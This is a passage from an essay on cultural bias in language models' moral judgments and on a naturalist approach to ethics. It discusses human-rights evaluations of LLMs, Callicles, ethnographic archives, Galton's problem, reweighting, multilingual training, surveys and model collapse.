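Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. The figures for the Universal Declaration tend to support this: the less Western model had more violations in eight of the ten possible pairs of the five models. But the same was true of only four pairs under the Southeast Asian declaration and five under each of the Arab and African charters, about what chance would produce. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, had more violations than BLOOM, the least Western, under all three regional documents.

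GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had similar scores for Western values but differed by two points under the Universal Declaration, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Something other than Western values must explain much of the variation. Post-training is a plausible explanation, since BLOOM's basic version had none.

The method of counting violations also has problems. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were the judges, so each assessed its own answers as well as those of the other two. One survey question asks how often the authorities in a country prevent opposition candidates from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government. That answer would be accurate in many countries, and giving it doesn't imply approval of the abuse.

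Zhou and colleagues checked 150 answers by hand and found that the judges had classified 91% correctly. But the judges reported violations in only about 14% of answers overall, so if the 150 answers were similar, a judge that never reported a violation would still have been right about 86% of the time. An error rate of 9% is also large compared with the difference of less than four points between the best and worst models.

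The study includes answers that nobody should want an AI to copy. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed with the statement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. BLOOM and GPT-3.5, the most Western model, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. But GPT-3.5 also answered that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Moving that answer toward the world average would make it worse.

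A naturalist doesn't have to move it, though. The Tajik answers are evidence of what people in Tajikistan accept, but a natural history is concerned with what is good for human beings, and the women's injuries are better evidence of that. An AI that learned the local majority's view and stopped there would be making the second error, this time with another society's views. It should include Tajik women's accounts of their marriages to learn how they live, but it shouldn't treat the majority's opinion as the right standard.

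Human rights documents can be parochial too. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, when most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. This is a reason to check its articles against what Africans have said since, starting with the African charter, but it doesn't make the articles false.

### Callicles against custom

Naturalists base their standards on the species, so they can also criticise the customs of their own society. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles tries to do this with justice. He says that the weak majority invented conventional morality to protect itself, and that it catches the strongest people young and tames them like lions by telling them that everyone should have an equal share. He thinks the strong naturally rule the weak and take more, as animals do and as Xerxes did when he invaded Greece, so an upbringing that makes people just stunts them.

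Thompson points out that Callicles can accept the entire form of the naturalist's argument. Callicles and Foot both judge the will against an account of how human beings live, but they disagree about the account. A reformer in Chennai could use the same form of argument to claim that people need a say in whom they live with, and that a family which teaches a daughter to have no wishes of her own has damaged her. The argument would apply even if every family in the city did the same, so a naturalist can criticize defects that are common in her own society.

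But an argument of this form can still have a bad premise. Callicles took his evidence from conquerors, who appear in history books far more often than farmers who share water peacefully for generations. A model trained on those books could get a similar impression of human life.

Hursthouse gives a better reason to reject Callicles's account, in a passage that Andreou quotes. If good human beings seized whatever they wanted and had no moral training, they would not look after children, and the children would all die of neglect. This seems decisive against the idea that everyone should live as Callicles recommends. It doesn't rule out that a few people might live that way and still be sound while the rest raise the children, which is why the possibility of multiple sound types is a problem for Foot. Thompson even thinks naturalists should grant that Callicles might be right about Martians,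 since they claim to know only that he is wrong about humans.

### Do today's models reason this way?

Today's models may not reach moral verdicts through claims about the species. A model's disapproval of Kavitha's marriage may come directly from its training text, which contains many sentences that condemn arranged marriage. Or post-training may have taught the model to base its verdicts on consent and harm, in which case the verdict would depend on whether she was free to refuse and would require no theory of how human beings marry. The finding that models' default ratings resemble American norms fits any of these explanations.

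An experiment could help to separate the effect of claims about the species from the effect of claims about what is common. Researchers could train three copies of a model on extra documents about a harmless invented custom, such as leaving an empty chair at dinner. The documents would attribute the custom to human beings for one copy, to most people for another, and to people in a particular country for the third. None would praise the custom or criticise anyone for neglecting it. The researchers would then ask each copy about a woman who never leaves an empty chair. If only the copy trained on claims about human beings criticised her, claims about the species would be affecting its verdicts. If the copy trained on claims about most people was just as critical, the model would seem to be treating what is common as right.

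Researchers could also alter a model's internal activity, as Abassy and colleagues did to change how common a property seemed to the model. The researchers would need to find the activity that corresponds to a practice being characteristic of humans, strengthen it, and check whether the model judged Kavitha more harshly while still believing that she had consented and was happy.

A simpler test is to correct the description. If a model condemns Kavitha because it assumes human beings choose their own spouses, its verdict should change once it accepts that many healthy human societies arrange marriages. If it accepts this and still condemns her, the verdict probably came from somewhere else. The model's own explanation would be weaker evidence, because a model that had only copied the verdict could still explain it by saying that people don't live this way.

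## Correcting the skew with other records, reweighting and local informants

Small societies have put very little of their own writing online, but anthropologists have written about them for well over a century. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) describes a computer search of that literature for moral values in 256 societies. The search is probably the closest thing yet to a machine-built natural history of human morals.

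### A machine reading of 256 societies

The search tested morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to the problems of living and working together. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

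Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, had already tested this by hand. They used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (detailed accounts of how a people lives) that anthropologists have indexed by subject, paragraph by paragraph. They sampled 60 societies from all the main regions of the world, each with at least 1,200 pages of material and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the relevant ones. They found 962 cases in which a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and in 961 of them the behaviour was good. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance.

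To cover more societies, Alfano and colleagues replaced the readers with word lists. They and five others wrote down words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness. They added related words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and removed the ones that didn't fit, such as the many words for male genitals that WordNet listed as related to "member". A program then computed what percentage of the words in each of the 9,653 paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics was on each list. They used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which percentages indicated that a paragraph expressed the value.

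The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | By hand, 60 societies | Word lists, same 60 | Word lists, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Returning favours | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the word lists add generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deferring to superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fair division | 15 | 58 | 43 |
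| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

Region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation between paragraphs. Most paragraphs contain no words from a given list, so paragraphs vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to region. The regional averages can still be far apart. For example, words for heroism made up 0.91% of the average paragraph about a European society and 0.27% of the average one about a North American society.

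The word lists were also not very accurate. Of the 2,436 paragraphs that people had coded, 138 expressed family values. The program found 110 of these, but it also flagged 469 paragraphs that did not express them. It classified about 80% of the paragraphs correctly, whereas labeling every paragraph as lacking family values would have been correct 94% of the time. If one flagged paragraph is enough to count a value as present, a society with ten paragraphs and no family values would have about a 90% chance of being counted as having them.

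Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates, but argue that it probably does so equally in all 256 societies, so the true figures for the other 196 should be close to those for the 60 hand-coded societies. That is plausible, and someone could check it by coding a few dozen of the 196 by hand. The word lists can't distinguish praise for helping relatives from criticism of it, so the evidence that people approve of such behavior still comes almost entirely from the 60 societies.

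### From a value found everywhere to the life form

If all seven values do occur everywhere, that would be good evidence that they are not just American customs. The theory also gives each value a purpose, which a natural history needs and can't get from a count alone. Foot defended promise-keeping in much the same way, by pointing to what people couldn't accomplish without it.

The purpose here is cooperation, but people can cooperate in ways that are bad for some of them. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied in who could own what, and that people sometimes owned other people. Where they do, respecting property can mean returning a runaway slave. Deference raises a similar problem. Superiors in every society have a reason to teach it and the means to do so, so it could be universal without being good for the people who defer. An AI that put "humans defer to their superiors"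 in its natural history might find fault with Kavitha, the accountant in Chennai, for turning down the first two men her parents suggested.

Many societies also condemn apparently harmless pleasures, including music and dance. Fitouchi, André and Baumard argue that this puritanism serves cooperation too. If they are right, the argument for including fairness in the human life form would seem to apply to a ban on dancing as well. A naturalist who wants to include fairness but not the ban has to ask what each does for the people who live with it.

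Some values may be missing because nobody looked for them. In a comment published with the hand-coded study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also care about sex, the treatment of the dead and being punched in the face. Curry and colleagues replied that cooperation may explain much of this, but their coders had looked for only seven behaviours. Bloom also asked what would count against the cooperation theory. The word-list search found Pashtun families who encourage children to steal and Bedouin who are proud of taking an enemy's cattle. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as bravery outweighing property. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can explain every exception as one value outweighing another.

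Even a complete list of values would not settle many moral questions, because societies rank the values differently. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gave an example from within a single tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and disapproved of theft, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with his father's wishes.

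### What ethnographic archives fix and what they bring in

An archive of this kind fixes one of the web's worst faults, because it can have as many pages on a people of a few thousand as on a large nation. But it has its own skew. Asia has nearly 60% of the world's population but supplied 18% of the paragraphs on ethics, while North America, including its many Native American peoples, supplied 29%. Another 75 societies in the archive had no paragraphs on ethics.

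A value can seem to be missing from a society because little was written about it. In the study of 60 societies, readers found all seven values among the Hokkien of Taiwan but only one among the Somali, which surely reflects the books more than the Somali. Readers tended to find more values in societies with more paragraphs about them, with a correlation of 0.43. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 18% of the variation, though Curry and colleagues conclude that coverage explains much of it. Some of the gaps may therefore be real. For example, one ethnographer reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers.

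Most of the writers were outsiders, and some worked for colonial governments. The archive's evidence on property among the Orokaiva of New Guinea comes from a 1930 book by F. E. Williams, the government anthropologist in what was then an Australian territory. The source on Bedouin cattle raids is H. R. P. Dickson, formerly Britain's political agent in Kuwait. Villagers have an obvious reason to tell a government officer that they disapprove of stealing. But Joseph Palacio, who wrote the passage on family duties among the Garifuna of Central America, was Garifuna himself.

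Careful observers can also contradict each other. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt and favour. Another wrote that the Navajo think of help as free and feel no duty to return it, and recalled a man saying "Thanks, you can do it again some day." Perhaps the two met different people, or one misunderstood. The archive usually describes a society as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether men and women, or rich and poor, would have given different accounts.

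In *Tabulated Nonsense?*, Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) tested the accuracy of the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that summarises ethnographies of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. They compared its entries with what 790,000 descendants of those societies, in 43 countries, said about themselves. The two were positively associated, so the ethnographers had recorded some real information, though an association doesn't show that any particular entry is right.

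Language models can be used instead of word lists to read this material, but they made many errors in one test. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to identify 121 features of rituals in 567 passages. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and combined the share of features a model found with the share of its findings that were correct. On the main set of features, the best average score was 0.41. Models were fairly good at identifying funerals and dancing, but bad at judging whether a ritual was distressing for the participants. They also tended to report features that were not there.

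None of the models was newer than 2025 and some were small, so current ones would probably score higher. But two human readers who coded six of the features agreed only moderately (0.57 out of 1 after allowing for chance). Where experts disagree about what a passage means, a better model has no agreed answer to match. Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) took a more cautious approach in *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, keeping people involved when they used GPT-4 to code accounts of ritual fasting in 56 societies.

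### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. Societies that share ancestors often share customs, and neighbours borrow from each other. *Parasites and politics* explains that, in Galton's terms, customs from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. For example, two peoples may both condemn theft because the same missionaries taught them the Ten Commandments.

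Treating related societies as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for a claim about all humans. Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in 54 societies and overall disapproval in none. If 5.4% of the world's societies disapproved, a random sample of 54 would miss them all only 5% of the time (0.946⁵⁴ ≈ 0.05), so a much higher rate is unlikely. But if borrowing and shared ancestry reduced the 54 societies to 20 independent cases, the same reasoning would exclude only rates above about 14%. Fair division turned up in just nine societies, so even if all nine were independent, as many as 28% of the world's societies could reject it.

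Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce this problem, and they accept that some of it remains. Modern surveys have the same difficulty. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* warns that countries are not independent data points either. One good remedy for a naturalist is to look for societies that had little contact with each other and give their agreement more weight.

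### Reweighting what is there

Another way to correct a skewed record is to count some documents more than others. In a sample of 1,000 documents from the three invented societies, X, Y and Z, each document gets a weight equal to its society's share of the population divided by that society's share of the documents.

| Society | Documents | Share of population | Weight of each document |
|---|---|---|---|
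| X | 700 | 15% | 0.15 ÷ 0.70 = 0.214 |
| Y | 200 | 45% | 0.45 ÷ 0.20 = 2.25 |
| Z | 100 | 40% | 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4 |

The weighted average now represents the population correctly, but it depends heavily on the few documents from Z. Statisticians measure this loss with a formula from Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 700 × 0.214² + 200 × 2.25² + 100 × 4², or about 2,645. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 2,645, or about 378. The weighted answer is roughly as reliable as one from 378 documents spread across the population in the right proportions.

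This assumes that the documents are independent, which is optimistic for a society described by outsiders. Suppose that five visitors wrote 20 documents each about Z, and that any two documents by the same visitor have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 documents then carry as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 9.5, independent ones, and the effective sample size for all three societies falls to about 56. If the visitors also misunderstood what they saw, a weight of 4 makes their mistakes count four times as much.

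Weighting can't represent a society with no text, because its weight would be its population share divided by zero. In the invented example, an analyst could fill the gap by assuming that Z, which has no text, resembles Y. The estimated share of families who give a baby its own room would then be 30.5%, quite close to the true 26.5%. But this works only because Y and Z happen to be similar, and an analyst with nothing from Z couldn't know that.

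### Counting people or counting societies

Weighting each society by its population gives the 26.5%, while counting each society once gives 40%, the average of 90%, 20% and 10%. The choice matters much more in the real world. There are about 16,000 Tsimane, roughly one part in 500,000 of humanity, so they have practically no influence on an average weighted by population, but they have as much influence as India when each society counts once.

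Counting societies also requires deciding what counts as one society. William Flower also raised this at Tylor's lecture, where he said that the method depends entirely on comparing units of equivalent value, according to the encyclopedia entry *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*. If an anthropologist divided X into three provinces with the same customs and counted each one, the average would rise from 40% to 60%. Real databases divide societies more finely in some places than in others. The Ethnographic Atlas covers Africa and western North America especially well, according to *Society set Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'* (Murdock, Textor and colleagues, 2024).

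A natural history doesn't strictly need either average, because its entries aren't about how common a practice is. Salazar (2022), in *The cross-cultural study of mind and behaviour*, points out that nobody asks entomologists to study the whole of ant experience, although they have seen only a small fraction of all ants. A naturalist does need to have seen the sound variants and the conditions in which they occur. Someone who can read only a few hundred accounts is more likely to find these by choosing widely separated societies than by choosing people at random, since more than a third of a random sample would come from India and China. Counting people is better for checking how many human beings a proposed standard would class as defective. If it would class three-quarters of them that way, the naturalist should re-examine the standard.

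### Training on more languages and cultures

Developers can also try to correct the model itself, most naturally by training it on more languages, but the benefits for moral questions seem limited so far. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with survey answers. The judgments changed with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. That fits the mixed results Eriksson and colleagues got when they questioned models in local languages.

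A model built in a particular country won't necessarily represent the people there. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), small models from the United States, Poland and China answered survey questions as 63 kinds of people, such as older Chinese women with little education. None did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was further from the Chinese public than any other model was from any of the three populations.

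Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained each model further on real answers from the five groups it had represented worst. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics chip. They report that it reduced the Polish model's bias by 16.8% and improved its representation of all five targeted groups. But after the training, the groups it represented worst were older Chinese people instead of older Americans. Developers who checked only the targeted groups would have missed this.

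A model asked to complete a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink may rate espresso above sikhye, a sweet rice drink. To correct this kind of error, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, trained four models to prefer the local item when a sentence mentioned the culture and to rate the local and Western items equally when it didn't. Across ten languages, the share of comparisons in which the models wrongly preferred the Western item fell from 43% to 24%. In sentences with no cultural cue, they preferred each item about half the time. An existing method of removing bias taught one model to prefer Korean items almost as strongly in sentences that had nothing to do with Korea as in sentences about it.

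This is useful for someone writing about Korea, but less so for a natural history, whose questions name no culture. Giving espresso and sikhye equal chances treats two cultures fairly, but it does not describe what human beings drink. A developer who wanted a model to describe the species would have to train it towards a different answer, such as that humans make drinks from local plants and share them with guests.

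### Asking people

The most direct remedy is to ask living people. Old texts can extend the record by centuries, but *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* warns against reading the *Analects* of Confucius and concluding that nobody in China needs to be asked. Surveys can show what people share as well as how they differ. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied considerably.

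Researchers can also use surveys to check a model. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East. The Western advantage was clearer than Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday behaviour, perhaps because these questions were about moral values.

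Most surveys record what people approve of, but a naturalist also wants to know how their lives are going. The Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities run with the polling company Gallup, comes closer to recording this. It follows more than 200,000 people in over 20 countries and asks them every year about their health, happiness, relationships, sense of purpose, character and money worries. In the first round, Indonesians reported the highest flourishing and Japanese people the lowest, so flourishing doesn't depend only on wealth. Some of the gap may exist because Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale.

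The same answer can also mean different things in different places. In the study of intentions and blame, people on the Fijian island of Yasawa seemed to care little whether an act was deliberate. Sperber notes in a comment for Cognition and Culture that some societies in that region have a norm against speculating about other people's reasons. So the Yasawans may have had views about intentions but thought it improper to express them. A rating from 1 to 5 can't show this, but an ethnographer who had lived there might have known.

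National surveys also reveal little about small peoples, since a random sample of 1,000 Bolivians would include only one or two Tsimane. And survey designers ask only about what occurs to them. If they all put their babies to sleep in separate rooms, they may ask at what age a baby should move to its own room and never learn that some parents would find the question strange.

Local informants can answer questions that nobody thought to put in a survey. An AI, or the people building it, could show a draft entry to informants in many societies and ask whether they know anyone who lives differently, and how it has worked out for that person. This doesn't take many informants in each place. If one family in ten follows some variant, and each informant describes one family chosen at random, 29 informants give a 95% chance of hearing about it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). But the informants might all be English-speaking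 schoolteachers, so it matters who picks them. They would also need the power to reject an entry, which the Kenyan data workers who grade answers by a company's guidelines do not have. For the Tsimane, this could be the first chance to correct what visitors have written about them.

### A record that AI is changing

AI may be making the written record narrower. In a 2025 experiment at Cornell University, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some wrote with an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' in both content and style. For example, the AI suggested pizza and Christmas to people who had other things in mind. The experiment was small and tested only one system, but millions of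 people now write with similar tools.

Rare customs are the most at risk when models learn from text that other models wrote. Suppose 1% of the accounts of weddings in a corpus describe an unusual custom, and a model writes 100 new accounts in which customs appear at the same rates. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions it. In that case, a later model trained only on those accounts could not learn that the custom exists. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones, the rarer material disappeared first. Keeping the original human text in the training mixture slows the loss considerably. This is a good reason to record people's own accounts of their lives soon, and to label them so that later developers can tell them from a model's imitation.
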